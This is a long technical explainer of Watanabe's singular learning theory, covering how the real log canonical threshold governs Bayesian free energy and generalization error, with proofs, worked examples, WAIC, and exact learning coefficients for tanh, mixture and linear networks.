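# Watanabe's singular learning theory: how the real log canonical threshold sets Bayesian free energy and generalization error

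## Why counting parameters fails for neural networks and mixtures

Singular learning theory is a mathematical theory of Bayesian learning for models in which many parameter settings give the same predictions. Neural networks are such models, and so are mixtures, which describe data as coming from several overlapping populations. Sumio Watanabe founded the theory at the Tokyo Institute of Technology in the late 1990s. Classical statistics measures a model's complexity by d/2, half its number of parameters. In *Algebraic Analysis for Non-Regular Learning Machines*, Watanabe replaced d/2 with a geometric number λ, the learning coefficient, which is called the real log canonical threshold (RLCT) in algebraic geometry. Some AI safety researchers now estimate λ for trained neural networks, although the theory concerns Bayesian learning and these networks are trained by gradient descent.

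Parameter counts are a poor guide to how well neural networks generalize. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) cites the finding that large networks reach zero training error even on labels that are pure noise, and that a two-layer network with 2n + k parameters can fit any labelling of n points in k dimensions. Yet large networks trained on real labels often predict new data well. A bound that depends only on the number of parameters cannot distinguish networks trained on real labels from those trained on noise.

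### The setting

A *model* p(x|w) gives a probability distribution over observations x for each setting w of its d parameters. For a neural network, w is the list of weights and x is an input paired with an output. The *true distribution* q(x) generates n independent observations X₁, …, Xₙ. The *prior* φ(w) is a probability density over the parameters before any data are observed. We assume for now that p(x|w) equals q(x) for at least one w.

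The *excess loss* of a parameter is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the truth to the model,

K(w) = ∫ q(x) log [q(x) / p(x|w)] dx,

the average amount of log-probability that one loses by predicting with p(x|w) instead of q(x). It is zero where the model reproduces the truth and positive everywhere else.

After n observations, Bayes' rule multiplies the prior weight of each parameter by the probability that it gave to the data. The result is the *posterior*:

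p(w|X₁, …, Xₙ) = φ(w) ∏ p(Xᵢ|w) / Zₙ, with Zₙ = ∫ φ(w) ∏ p(Xᵢ|w) dw.

The normalizing constant Zₙ is the probability that the model and prior together assign to the data. Its negative logarithm, Fₙ = −log Zₙ, is called the *free energy*, a term from statistical mechanics. If two models seemed equally plausible before the data were seen, the one with the lower free energy should be preferred, because it assigned the data a higher probability.

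Someone who knew the true distribution q would still have a total log loss of nSₙ, where Sₙ = −(1/n) Σ log q(Xᵢ) is the empirical entropy of the sample. The remainder, Fₙ − nSₙ, is the stochastic complexity, which is the extra loss from having to learn q from the data.

To predict the next observation, a Bayesian averages p(x|w) over the posterior. Write p̂ₙ(x) for that average. The *Bayes generalization error* is its divergence from the truth,

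Gₙ = ∫ q(x) log [q(x) / p̂ₙ(x)] dx.

Free energy and generalization error are closely tied. The probability that p̂ₙ gives to the next observation is exactly Zₙ₊₁/Zₙ, so the log-loss on that observation is Fₙ₊₁ − Fₙ. Averaging over data sets and subtracting the entropy S of the truth gives an identity that appears in Watanabe (2024), in *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics*:

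E[Gₙ] = E[Fₙ₊₁] − E[Fₙ] − S.

The expected generalization error is therefore the increase in expected stochastic complexity from one more observation. If the expected complexity grows like C log n, the error is about C/n.

### The regular baseline

A model is *regular* when it has a single best parameter w₀ and the loss curves upward from w₀ in every direction. The *Fisher information matrix* I(w₀) records that curvature. It is the d × d matrix of second derivatives of K at w₀, and in a regular model it is invertible. Near w₀ the excess loss is then a quadratic bowl,

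K(w) ≈ ½ (w − w₀)ᵀ I(w₀) (w − w₀).

A parameter's posterior weight relative to w₀ is roughly exp(−nK(w)). That weight becomes small once nK(w) is well above 1, which happens at a distance of about n^(−1/2) from w₀. So the posterior approaches a Gaussian of width about n^(−1/2) in each of d directions, and the prior volume under it is about n^(−d/2). The Gaussian integral makes this precise: it contributes a factor (2π/n)^(d/2) det I(w₀)^(−1/2) to Zₙ. Taking minus the logarithm gives

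Fₙ = nSₙ + (d/2) log n + a remainder that stays bounded in probability,

and the identity above turns the logarithm into an expected generalization error of about d/(2n). Each parameter costs half a log n. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a standard score for choosing between models, consists of the loss at the best-fitting parameter plus this penalty.

The simplest case can be checked exactly. The model is a Gaussian with unknown mean w and variance 1, the true mean is 0, and the prior on w is a standard Gaussian. The expected stochastic complexity is ½ log(n+1) − n/(2(n+1)), which approaches ½ log n plus a constant as n grows. The coefficient of log n is therefore half the number of parameters, which is one here.

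### How networks and mixtures lose their single best parameter

Amari, Park and Ozeki (2006), in *Singularities Affect Dynamics of Learning in Neuromanifolds*, analyze a neural network with one hidden unit. Its output is y = v tanh(w·x) plus Gaussian noise, where w holds the input weights and v is the output weight. Suppose the true output is only noise. The network matches this when v = 0, and w can then take any value because it no longer affects the output. The network also matches when w = 0, whatever the value of v. The best parameters therefore form two sets, v = 0 and w = 0, which cross at the origin.

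Along v = 0, the derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to w is zero, so the corresponding rows of the Fisher matrix are zero and the matrix has no inverse. The Gaussian integral above would then involve dividing by the square root of a zero determinant. The problem is worse at the crossing, v = w = 0, where every second derivative of K is zero. This is because v tanh(w·x) is close to v(w·x) for small weights, so with a single input K is close to a constant times v²w².

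The cause is the same in larger networks. Fukumizu proved in *Active Learning in Multilayer Perceptrons* that the Fisher matrix of a network with one layer of sigmoid hidden units is singular if and only if some hidden unit is redundant. A unit is redundant if its input weights are all zero, its output weights are all zero, or its input weights and threshold match those of another unit up to an overall sign. When two units have identical input weights and thresholds, the network's output depends only on the sum of their output weights, so raising one and lowering the other by the same amount leaves the output unchanged.

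Mixtures behave similarly. A model might mix two Gaussian populations, with means μ₁ and μ₂ and proportions v and 1 − v, when the data really come from one population with mean μ₀. Amari and colleagues list three lines of parameters that fit perfectly. On the first, both means equal μ₀ and v is free. On the second, v = 0 and μ₂ = μ₀, so the population with mean μ₁ has no members and μ₁ can be anything. On the third, v = 1 and μ₁ = μ₀, so μ₂ is free for the same reason. The first line meets each of the other two.

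Parameter counting can fail even if exact redundancy never occurs with real data. For tanh units, if the truth needs every unit, classical theory does hold once n is large enough, but n may have to be very large. Watanabe points out in *Algebraic Information Geometry for Learning Machines with Singularities* that quadratic approximations already fail when a network is almost redundant, and that people commonly use networks that are rather complex for their sample size. In such cases, the set of near-optimal parameters does not look like an ellipsoid. Practitioners ran into the consequences before there was a theory of them. Amari and colleagues credit Hagiwara, Toda and Usui with noticing in 1993 that the Akaike information criterion, another score that penalizes each parameter, chose network sizes badly, and with tracing the failure to singularities.

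Networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output max(0, z), are singular whatever the true distribution is. Doubling a unit's input weights and halving its output weights leaves the function unchanged. In AXRP's *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (2024), the mathematician Daniel Murfet calls such symmetries generic and boring. He says they are enough to prove that a network is singular, but there would be little reason to care if they were the only degeneracy. These symmetries are present at every ordinary parameter. The degeneracy of a redundant unit depends on how simple the true distribution is compared with the model, so it can differ between data sources.

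### Measuring complexity by volume

Replacing d with the rank of the Fisher matrix counts only the directions in which the model changes. This works when the spare parameters have no effect on the model, but fails where branches of the set of optimal parameters cross. *DSLT 1. The RLCT Measures the Effective Dimension of Neural Networks* illustrates the failure with a loss whose second derivatives all vanish at the minimum. The rank there is zero, which would imply no complexity penalty, even though the model's predictions depend on its parameters.

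Volume is a better measure. Let V(ε) be the prior probability of the parameters whose excess loss is at most ε. As ε shrinks to zero,

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

for some constant c > 0. The exponent λ is the *learning coefficient*, a positive rational number, and the whole number m, between 1 and d, is its *multiplicity*. In a regular model the region is an ellipsoid with radii proportional to √ε, so its volume is proportional to ε^(d/2), and λ = d/2 with m = 1.

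Four simple losses show what else can happen. Each comes from a Gaussian model with variance ½ and mean f(w), where f is different in each example. The true mean is 0, so K(w) = f(w)² exactly. The prior is uniform on [−1, 1], or on the square [−1, 1]² when there are two parameters.

With f = w, the model is regular and the loss is K = w². The condition K ≤ ε means |w| ≤ √ε, an interval of length 2√ε. The prior density is ½, so V(ε) = ε^(1/2).

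With f = w², the loss is w⁴. The only best parameter is still w = 0, but the loss near it is flatter than any parabola. The parameters with loss at most ε form the interval |w| ≤ ε^(1/4), and λ falls to 1/4. So a model can be singular without having a continuum of best parameters.

With f = u + v, the loss is (u+v)² and the optimal parameters form the line v = −u. The parameters with loss below ε form a strip around this line. The strip's width is proportional to √ε and its length hardly changes with ε, so λ = 1/2 even though there are two parameters. This is a simplified version of the pair of identical hidden units. The Fisher matrix has rank 1 here, and half its rank correctly gives λ.

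With f = ab, the loss is a²b², the local form of the one-unit network. The region |ab| ≤ √ε is a cross around the two axes, with arms that thicken towards the centre. Its area in the positive quadrant is √ε plus the integral of √ε/a from a = √ε to 1, which equals √ε (1 + ½ log 1/ε). The exponent of ε is again 1/2, but the crossing of the axes adds a logarithmic factor, so m = 2.

| Loss K | Parameters | V(ε) | λ | m | V at ε = 0.0001 |
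|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w² | 1 | ε^(1/2) | 1/2 | 1 | 0.01 |
| w⁴ | 1 | ε^(1/4) | 1/4 | 1 | 0.1 |
| (u+v)² | 2 | ε^(1/2) − ε/4 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.01 |
| a²b² | 2 | ε^(1/2) (1 + ½ log 1/ε) | 1/2 | 2 | 0.056 |
| u² + v² (regular, for comparison) | 2 | πε/4 | 1 | 1 | 0.00008 |

When one crossing set is flatter than the others, it determines the exponent. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) give the example a²b⁴, where λ is 1/4, in *The Local Learning Coefficient*.

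### Why more volume means a smaller penalty

Averaged over data sets, the log-probability of the data is nK(w) higher under the truth than under a parameter w. If K(w) is below 1/n, w is barely distinguishable from the truth given n samples. If K(w) is many times 1/n, w predicts the data so much worse that it adds almost nothing to Zₙ. So Zₙ is roughly the probability of the data under the truth, multiplied by the share of the prior where K(w) is below 1/n. The stochastic complexity is then about −log V(1/n), which the volume law with ε = 1/n gives as λ log n − (m−1) log log n plus a constant. This argument ignores the random fluctuations of the sample, which a proof has to control.

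The last column of the table is V(1/n) for n = 10,000. At this n, the loss a²b² has about 700 times as much near-optimal prior volume as the regular loss u² + v², although both have two parameters. If both models contain the true distribution, the data are therefore roughly 700 times as probable under the singular model.

The same quantity is the length of the message a sender needs to communicate a good distribution to a receiver with the same model. The sender only has to point to a region of parameters, which takes fewer bits when the region is larger. The calculation of Lau and colleagues implies that halving an already small error tolerance adds λ bits when m = 1, or half a bit per parameter in a regular model. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, show that the sensible tolerance for n observations is of order 1/n, since a finer one would make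 distinctions that the data cannot support. They construct a code that is longer than the ideal code by λ log n − (m−1) log log n, up to a bounded term.

BIC therefore penalizes a singular model too heavily. In *Evidence Slopes and Effective Dimension in Singular Linear Models*, Rao proved that the leading error is (d/2 − λ) log n for linear models with an exact formula for Zₙ, and confirmed this numerically. The error grows without limit as n increases.

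For singular models in general, under conditions that include a smooth prior and a K with a convergent power series around each point, the two central formulas of the theory are

E[Fₙ] = nS + λ log n − (m−1) log log n + O(1),

E[Gₙ] = λ/n + o(1/n).

O(1) stands for a term that stays bounded as n grows, and o(1/n) for one that shrinks faster than 1/n. When λ = d/2 and m = 1, the formulas reduce to those for regular models.

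## What Watanabe proved, and how

Watanabe published the free-energy formula in conference papers in 1999 and set out the analysis in a full-length journal article, *Algebraic Analysis for Nonidentifiable Learning Machines*, in 2001. The book *Algebraic Geometry and Statistical Learning Theory* followed in 2009. The 1999 theorem describes the free energy averaged over data sets, while the book's main theorem also describes the free energy of a single random data set.

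Write Kₙ(w) = (1/n) Σ log [q(Xᵢ)/p(Xᵢ|w)] for the excess loss measured on the sample. Its average over data sets is K(w). The expected stochastic complexity, F̄(n) = E[Fₙ] − nS, is then

F̄(n) = −E[ log ∫ exp(−nKₙ(w)) φ(w) dw ].

In the 1999 paper, Watanabe assumes that at least one parameter reproduces the true distribution. The prior must be infinitely differentiable and zero outside a bounded region. The log-loss log q(x) − log p(x|w) must be analytic in w, meaning it equals its Taylor series near every parameter. The series' radius of convergence must stay above some positive minimum for all x and w. A small tanh network with bounded inputs meets these conditions, but a ReLU network does not because max(0, z) has a corner at zero.

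Under these assumptions there are a positive rational number λ, a whole number m and a constant C such that, for every n ≥ 2,

|F̄(n) − λ log n + (m−1) log log n| < C.

### The proof

The first step removes the randomness of the sample. The expression log ∫ exp(f(w)) φ(w) dw is a convex function of f, so Jensen's inequality says that its average over random f is at least its value at the average f. Setting f = −nKₙ gives

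F̄(n) ≤ −log ∫ exp(−nK(w)) φ(w) dw.

The right-hand side depends on the parameters only through K. Let v(t) be the derivative of the near-optimal volume V(t), so that v(t) dt is the prior probability of a loss between t and t + dt. The integral becomes ∫ exp(−nt) v(t) dt, and for large n only the behaviour of v near t = 0 matters. Watanabe finds that behaviour from a *zeta function*,

ζ(z) = ∫ K(w)^z φ(w) dw = ∫ t^z v(t) dt.

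If v(t) behaves like t^(λ−1) (log 1/t)^(m−1) near zero, then ζ(z) diverges like 1/(z+λ)^m as z decreases to −λ, so the largest pole of ζ is −λ, with order m. For the regular loss w² with a uniform prior on [−1, 1], ζ(z) = 1/(2z+1), which has a simple pole at −1/2. For the crossing a²b², ζ(z) = 1/(2z+1)², which has a double pole at −1/2.

The integral converges only for z to the right of −λ, so ζ has to be extended before one can speak of its poles. Watanabe uses a theorem from algebraic analysis: for every analytic K there are a differential operator D and a polynomial b(z) with

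D K^(z+1) = b(z) K^z.

For K = w², D is the second derivative and b(z) = (2z+2)(2z+1). Replacing K^z in the zeta integral by D K^(z+1)/b(z) and integrating by parts moves the derivatives onto the smooth prior and raises the power of K by one, so the new integral converges further to the left. Repeating the step extends ζ to the whole complex plane. Poles can come only from zeros of b, possibly shifted by whole numbers. Those zeros are negative rational numbers, which is why λ is rational.

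To locate the largest pole, Watanabe uses resolution of singularities. Hironaka proved in 1964 that new coordinates w = g(u) exist, in finitely many patches, in which the loss is a product of powers:

K(g(u)) = u₁^(2k₁) ⋯ u_d^(2k_d),

φ(g(u)) |g′(u)| = b(u) |u₁^(h₁) ⋯ u_d^(h_d)|.

Here b(u) is now a positive function, and |g′(u)| is the factor by which the map stretches volume. The exponents k describe how flat the loss is, and the exponents h describe how much prior volume lies nearby. The zeta integral splits into one factor per coordinate, and ∫ u^(2kz+h) du from 0 to 1 equals 1/(2kz + h + 1). Hence

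λ = min (hⱼ + 1)/(2kⱼ),

where the minimum runs over all coordinates in all patches with kⱼ > 0. The multiplicity m is the largest number of coordinates in a single patch that reach the minimum.

The loss K = u² + v⁴, with a uniform prior, is a sum, so one cannot read off the exponents directly. Substituting u = s²t and v = s turns the loss into s⁴(t² + 1) and the area element du dv into s² ds dt. Since t² + 1 is never zero, only s matters, with 2k = 4 and h = 2, and the ratio is 3/4. A second patch, u = s² and v = st, covers the remaining directions and also gives 3/4. *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics* (Watanabe, 2022) gives a general rule that agrees with this result. When a loss is a sum of terms in separate parameters, their learning coefficients add, here 1/2 for u² and 1/4 for v⁴. For a product of such terms, the smaller coefficient applies. The 1999 paper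 applies the same method to a network of two tanh units with four parameters and obtains λ = 2/3.

A loss has many resolutions, but they all give the same λ and m, because changing variables does not affect the value of the zeta integral.

Once the pole is known, inverting the transform gives v(t) ≈ c t^(λ−1) (log 1/t)^(m−1) for small t. Substituting s = nt then shows that ∫ exp(−nt) v(t) dt is close to a constant times n^(−λ) (log n)^(m−1). The negative logarithm of this approximation is λ log n − (m−1) log log n plus a constant, which completes the upper bound.

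For the lower bound, Watanabe has to show that a random sample cannot make the parameters look much better than they are. Define

Aₙ = sup √n |Kₙ(w) − K(w)| / √K(w),

the largest deviation of the sample loss over all parameters, relative to the square root of the true loss. The delicate part is near the optimal set, where numerator and denominator both go to zero. Watanabe expands the log-loss there as a sum of terms gⱼ(w) fⱼ(x, w) and shows that both the squared deviation and K are controlled by Σ gⱼ(w)². It follows that the average of Aₙ² stays below a constant for all n. The definition of Aₙ and the inequality ab ≤ (a² + b²)/2 then give

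nKₙ(w) ≥ nK(w) − Aₙ √(nK(w)) ≥ ½ (nK(w) − Aₙ²).

So F̄(n) is at least −log ∫ exp(−nK(w)/2) φ(w) dw minus half the average of Aₙ². The integral is the earlier one with n replaced by n/2, which changes λ log n only by the constant λ log 2. The two bounds therefore differ by a bounded amount.

### From free energy to prediction error

The expected generalization error equals F̄(n+1) − F̄(n) for any model, any true distribution and any n, as Watanabe emphasizes in *A Statistical Difference between Single-Layer Learning and Hierarchical Learning* (2026). Applying this identity to the theorem's leading terms gives λ/n minus a smaller term of about (m−1)/(n log n).

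This does not prove the formula for the error. The theorem only keeps the remainder between −C and C, so the remainder could still change by a fixed amount from n to n+1, which would be far larger than λ/n when n is large. Watanabe's 1999 paper therefore states only what the expansion of the error must be if one exists. Even without that assumption, the expected errors of the successive predictions for the first n observations add up to F̄(n), which is within a constant of λ log n − (m−1) log log n.

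Later work closed the gap by analyzing the posterior itself. In the resolved coordinates, Watanabe writes the sample loss as

nKₙ(g(u)) = n u^(2k) − √n u^k ξₙ(u),

where u^k is short for the product of the uⱼ^(kⱼ), and ξₙ converges to a Gaussian random function as n grows. Dividing by √K is harmless here, because K is a product of even powers and the log-loss contains the factor u^k. The bounded remainder in the free energy becomes a random term with a known limiting distribution. The same representation gives the posterior averages that determine the error, and E[Gₙ] = λ/n + o(1/n) follows without assuming an expansion.

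The newer proofs also allow some true distributions outside the model. K(w) then means the expected log-loss at w minus the lowest that the model can reach, at w₀, and λ/n is the error on top of that unavoidable loss. The price is a *finite-variance condition*. With f(x, w) = log [p(x|w₀)/p(x|w)], there must be a constant c such that

∫ q(x) f(x, w)² dx ≤ c K(w).

The condition holds if the model contains the truth or is regular, and can fail otherwise. Suppose the model places the mean of a two-dimensional Gaussian on the unit circle while the true mean is the centre. All points on the circle are equally far from the true mean, so K is zero everywhere. Yet f is not zero, because two points on the circle assign different probabilities to the same observation. Chance will push the sample mean towards one side, and after n observations the points on that side will have a higher log likelihood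 by an amount of order √n, far larger than any multiple of log n. Watanabe (2010), in *Asymptotic Learning Curve and Renormalizable Condition in Statistical Learning Theory*, gives a condition under which the usual learning curves hold even for a singular model that does not contain the truth, and studies a case that violates it and has different curves. Real data rarely come from a distribution that the model contains, so this condition matters more in practice than the smoothness assumptions.

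### Training error and WAIC

The learning coefficient alone does not determine how well the Bayesian prediction fits the training data. Let Tₙ be the average of log [q(Xᵢ)/p̂ₙ(Xᵢ)] over the sample. If the truth is in the model,

E[Tₙ] = (λ − 2ν)/n + o(1/n).

The *singular fluctuation* ν is the limit, as n grows, of n/2 times the posterior variance of log p(Xᵢ|w), averaged over data sets. For a Gaussian with unknown mean, the posterior variance of w is about 1/n, so the log-probability of a typical observation also has variance about 1/n, and ν = 1/2. In any regular model that contains the true distribution, ν = d/2. Generalization and training error then differ by d/n on average, which is the correction in the Akaike information criterion.

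In singular models the difference is 2ν/n, and ν is generally unknown, but one can measure the variance that defines it. The *widely applicable information criterion* (WAIC) is

WAIC = −(1/n) Σ log p̂ₙ(Xᵢ) + (1/n) Σ Var_w[log p(Xᵢ|w)].

The first term is the training loss, and the second is the average posterior variance of the log-probability. The expected value of WAIC equals the expected log-loss on new data up to o(1/n), and WAIC can be computed without knowing λ or the true distribution. *Asymptotic Equivalence of Bayes Cross Validation and Widely Applicable Information Criterion* (2010) shows that leave-one-out cross-validation, which predicts each observation from all the others, matches WAIC to this order. The two can differ in regression with fixed inputs, where Watanabe finds that only WAIC still estimates the right loss.

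WAIC is right on average, but it is unusually low for samples that lead to unusually bad predictions. This is because, once the loss of the best parameter is subtracted from each, the true generalization loss and WAIC add up to 2λ/n, with an error smaller than 1/n.

### Which region of parameters the posterior prefers

Suppose one divides the prior into r pieces, each covering a region of parameter space. The integral Zₙ is the sum of the integrals over the regions, and minus the logarithm of each is a local free energy. In Watanabe (2024), in *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework*, the local free energy of region k is

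nLₖ + λₖ log n,

up to terms of order log log n. Lₖ is the lowest expected log-loss in the region, and λₖ is the learning coefficient there. The posterior probability of a region is proportional to exp(−local free energy), so nearly all of it goes to the region where this sum is smallest. The total free energy lies within log r of that minimum.

If two regions reach the same loss but their learning coefficients differ by Δλ, the posterior probability of the region with the smaller coefficient grows relative to the other's by a factor n^(Δλ). If the region with the smaller coefficient has the higher loss, the favored region depends on n. For example, if region A's loss is lower by 0.01 per observation and region B's learning coefficient is lower by 5, A has the higher posterior probability once 0.01n exceeds 5 log n, near n = 4,170.

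| n | A's advantage in fit, 0.01n | B's advantage in complexity, 5 log n | Preferred region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 34.5 | B, by a factor of e^24.5 |
| 3,600 | 36.0 | 40.9 | B, by a factor of about 140 |
| 4,170 | 41.7 | 41.7 | neither |
| 4,740 | 47.4 | 42.3 | A, by a factor of about 160 |
| 10,000 | 100.0 | 46.1 | A, by a factor of e^53.9 |

These figures use expected losses and omit the constant terms, so in an actual sample the switch can come much earlier or later. If A contains the true distribution and B's best distribution is close to it, the log-probability ratio of one observation has a variance of about twice the loss gap, or 0.02. Over 4,170 observations, the sum of these ratios has a standard deviation of about 9, enough to move the switch by roughly a thousand observations.

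The posterior can favour a region that predicts worse. Within a region the expected loss on new data is about Lₖ + λₖ/n, so A predicts better once 5/n is below 0.01, which means n is above 500. Between 500 and about 4,170 observations, the posterior still favours the region with worse predictions, because the free energy includes all the errors made since the first observation, even those made when A had too little data. Watanabe notes the mismatch in general terms and adds that such jumps make it hard to tell whether a learning process has gone wrong. The jumps occur only if the model can change its features. Watanabe contrasts networks that learn all their weights with networks whose hidden layer stays fixed, where the posterior has no separate singularities to jump between.

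### Where the theorem stops

The learning coefficient λ depends on the prior, the model and the truth. If the prior is positive at some best parameter, λ is at most d/2, because K grows no faster than the squared distance from that parameter, so the near-optimal region contains a ball of radius proportional to √ε. Jeffreys' prior breaks this condition. Statisticians often use it because it does not depend on how they parameterize the model. Its density is proportional to the square root of the determinant of the Fisher matrix, which is zero at singularities, so the prior puts almost no weight near them. A proposition in *Blow-up Algorithm for Sum-of-Products Polynomials and Real Log Canonical Thresholds* (2023) states that λ is at least d/2 with this prior.

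A Gaussian model with mean w² and loss w⁴ shows how the prior changes λ. With a uniform prior, λ is 1/4. Jeffreys' prior has density |w| on [−1, 1], which raises h from 0 to 1 and λ to (1+1)/4 = 1/2, the regular value. The low error of singular models thus requires a prior that puts enough weight near the degenerate parameters.

The result also requires averaging over the posterior. For the single parameter that fits the sample best, Watanabe shows that the expected loss exceeds the minimum by 1/(2n) times the average of the maximum of ξ(u)² over all best parameters, under a mild condition on the exponents k. In a regular model this is again d/(2n). In a singular model the maximum is taken over a whole set of parameters, so the fit has more ways to follow the noise. The same redundancy that lowers the Bayesian error can therefore raise the error of the best-fitting parameter. Networks trained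 by gradient descent also end at a single parameter, though not necessarily the best-fitting one.

Finally, the theorem is asymptotic. It fixes the model and lets n grow, and it gives no sample size beyond which the remainder is small. This is a serious restriction for networks with more parameters than training examples. Wang and Yang (2026), in *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory*, prove a bound for finite samples. PAC-Bayes bounds limit, with high probability, the average loss over a distribution of parameters that may depend on the data. Wang and Yang take the posterior, with any suitable loss in place of the negative log-likelihood, and show that with probability at least 1 − δ the average excess loss is at most

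(A/n) [λ log n − (m−1) log log n + log(2/δ) + C₀].

A and C₀ do not depend on n. The main assumption is a stronger version of the finite-variance condition that also limits the tails of the excess loss. Wang and Yang verify it for squared loss with bounded predictions and for logistic loss under some restrictions.

The bound is looser than λ/n by a factor of log n, and its constants are large. For squared loss with predictions between −1 and 1 and noise of unit scale, the theorem requires A to be at least 144. C₀ can matter even more. In the application to matrix completion, which fills in a d₁ × d₂ matrix as a product of two factors with inner dimension H, λ is at most H(d₁ + d₂)/2, but the constant term in the bound is of order H²(d₁ + d₂) times a logarithm of the matrix size. Unless n is enormous, this term exceeds λ log n, so λ has more effect on how the bound shrinks with n than on its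 size at realistic sample sizes.

Muta and Imaizumi (2026), in *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models*, prove results that do not involve a posterior. At any local minimum of an analytic expected loss, they show that the rank of the matrix of second derivatives is at most 2λ, where λ is the local learning coefficient. They also show that, for any resolution τ above some threshold ρ, parameters near a global minimum can produce at most (1 + C/(τ − ρ))^(2λ) loss functions that are distinct at that resolution. Classical bounds have the number of parameters in place of 2λ. From this they derive a bound of order √(λ/n) on the gap between training loss and expected loss in the neighbourhood, whatever algorithm chose the parameter. This bound is much weaker than Watanabe's λ/n rate. With λ = 50 and n = 10,000, √(λ/n) is 0.07 and λ/n is 0.005. The bound also takes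 the neighbourhood as given, and does not establish whether training will reach one where λ is small.

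## Exact values for layered networks and mixtures

Hironaka's theorem guarantees that suitable coordinates exist for every analytic loss, but mathematicians have to find them separately for each kind of model. They have exact values of λ for linear networks, some small nonlinear networks and some simple mixtures, but only upper bounds for many other models.

### Two tanh units

The example in Watanabe's 1999 paper is a network with one input, two tanh units and one output,

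f(x) = a tanh(bx) + c tanh(dx),

plus Gaussian noise of variance 1. In this example d is a weight, and the number of parameters is four. The true function is zero, so K is half the mean squared output.

Expanding tanh gives f(x) = (ab + cd)x − (ab³ + cd³)x³/3 + …. The later coefficients add no new conditions, because they are combinations of the first two. For instance, ab⁵ + cd⁵ equals (b² + d²)(ab³ + cd³) − b²d²(ab + cd). Near the origin, K therefore lies between constant multiples of

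(ab + cd)² + (ab³ + cd³)²,

and constant factors do not affect λ. Watanabe's change of coordinates is

a = s, b = t³v − tuv, c = suv, d = t.

Then ab + cd = st³v, and ab³ + cd³ is the same product times u + v²(t² − u)³. The loss becomes

s²t⁶v² [1 + (u + v²(t² − u)³)²],

where the bracket is never below 1. The map stretches volume by |st³v|. The rule (h+1)/(2k) gives (1+1)/2 = 1 for s, (3+1)/6 = 2/3 for t and (1+1)/2 = 1 for v. Hence λ = 2/3 and m = 1, while half the parameter count is 2.

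The minimum comes from t = 0, where both input weights b and d are zero and the output weights are free. The value there can be checked without the full resolution. At a typical such point, ab + cd can be used as a coordinate, and it contributes 1/2. When that coordinate is zero, the remaining loss is proportional to b⁶, which contributes 1/6.

At n = 1,000, the penalty λ log n is about 4.6. Using half the parameter count in place of λ would raise it to 13.8, which would lower the probability of the data by a factor of 10,000, ignoring constants.

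### A budget rule for wider networks

Kurumadani (2026), in *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks*, gives an upper bound for networks with one hidden layer and any number of units. The activation function must be analytic and zero at zero, as tanh is. Suppose that the network has more hidden units than the truth needs. Kurumadani compares the bound on 2λ to a shopping trip:

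- The parameters of the needed units count in full.
- The spare units' input weights are a budget for buying further items, cheapest first, with fractions allowed.
- The number of items cannot exceed the number of output weights on the spare units.

The spare units could wrongly add terms such as x or x³ to the output. For tanh with one input and one output, there is one such term of each odd degree.

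The budget reflects a trade-off in volume. To keep the loss below ε, one can shrink the spare input weights to size ε^τ, which multiplies the volume by ε^τ for each weight. If the term of degree k is still too large, the output weights must also nearly cancel it, which multiplies the volume by a further ε^(1/2 − kτ). For two tanh units and a true function of zero, the best choice is τ = 1/6. The cubic term is then already small enough, so only the linear term must be cancelled. Shrinking the input weights adds 1/3 to the exponent and cancelling the linear term adds another 1/3, for a total of 2/3.

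Counting odd numbers gives the same answer. Subtract 1, 3, 5 and so on from the number of units until nothing is left, counting a fraction for the last number if only part of it fits. The bound on λ is half the count. Two units cover the 1 and a third of the 3, so the count is 4/3 and λ ≤ 2/3. Ten units cover 1, 3, 5 and a seventh of the 7, so the bound is 11/7, while d/2 is 10. Since the first k odd numbers add up to k², a network with k² units has a bound of k/2. With 100 units, the bound is 5, while d/2 is 100.

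For one input, the rule agrees with exact values that Miki Aoyagi published in 2009 for tanh and some other activations. The result depends on which derivatives of the activation are nonzero at zero. For e^x − 1, every derivative is nonzero there, and ten units have λ = 2. For the swish function x/(1 + e^(−x)), only the derivatives of order 1, 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on are nonzero, and the bound for ten units is 7/4.

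When the truth needs some units, a spare unit can also copy one of them. In the network with two tanh units, suppose that the truth needs one. The needed unit's two parameters count in full. If the spare unit has zero weights, it buys one item and the bound is 3/2. If it copies the needed unit, the cheapest item costs 2, because the needed unit already accounts for first-order changes. The spare unit then buys half an item, and λ is 5/4. The same four parameters thus have three different learning coefficients:

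| Tanh units the truth needs | λ | λ log n at n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2/3 | 4.6 |
| 1 | 5/4 | 8.6 |
| 2 | 2 | 13.8 |

With several inputs, the rule can give a loose bound. Kurumadani's example is a linear network with k inputs, k hidden units and k outputs, where the true function is zero. The bound is k²/2, but the exact value is 3k²/8 when k is even.

### Linear networks

A two-layer linear network multiplies its input by a matrix A and then by a matrix B. Statisticians call the model reduced-rank regression, because the hidden layer limits the rank of BA. Its layers have N inputs, H hidden units and M outputs, and the true matrix has rank R. Aoyagi and Watanabe found the learning coefficient in 2005. In the form given by Ferry, Monod and Yano (2026), in *Singular Geometry of Low-Rank Adaptation*, it is

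λ = ½ min over s of [(M+N)R − R² + s(M−R) + (N−R−s)(H−R−s)],

where s runs over the whole numbers from 0 to min(N, H) − R. The multiplicity is 2 if two values of s reach the minimum and 1 otherwise.

When the true function is zero, the expression in brackets is sM + (N−s)(H−s). A matrix A of rank s satisfies (N−s)(H−s) independent conditions, and B must then satisfy sM more to make the product zero. So λ is half the smallest number of conditions that produce the true function.

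With four units in every layer, the network has 32 parameters and d/2 = 16. The exact values are much lower:

| True rank R | λ | m |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 1 |
| 1 | 7 | 2 |
| 2 | 7.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 |
| 4 | 8 | 1 |

Much of the drop from 16 occurs because the network can only compute a 4 × 4 matrix. That matrix has 16 entries, so λ cannot exceed 8. Only the drop from 8 to 6 depends on how simple the true distribution is.

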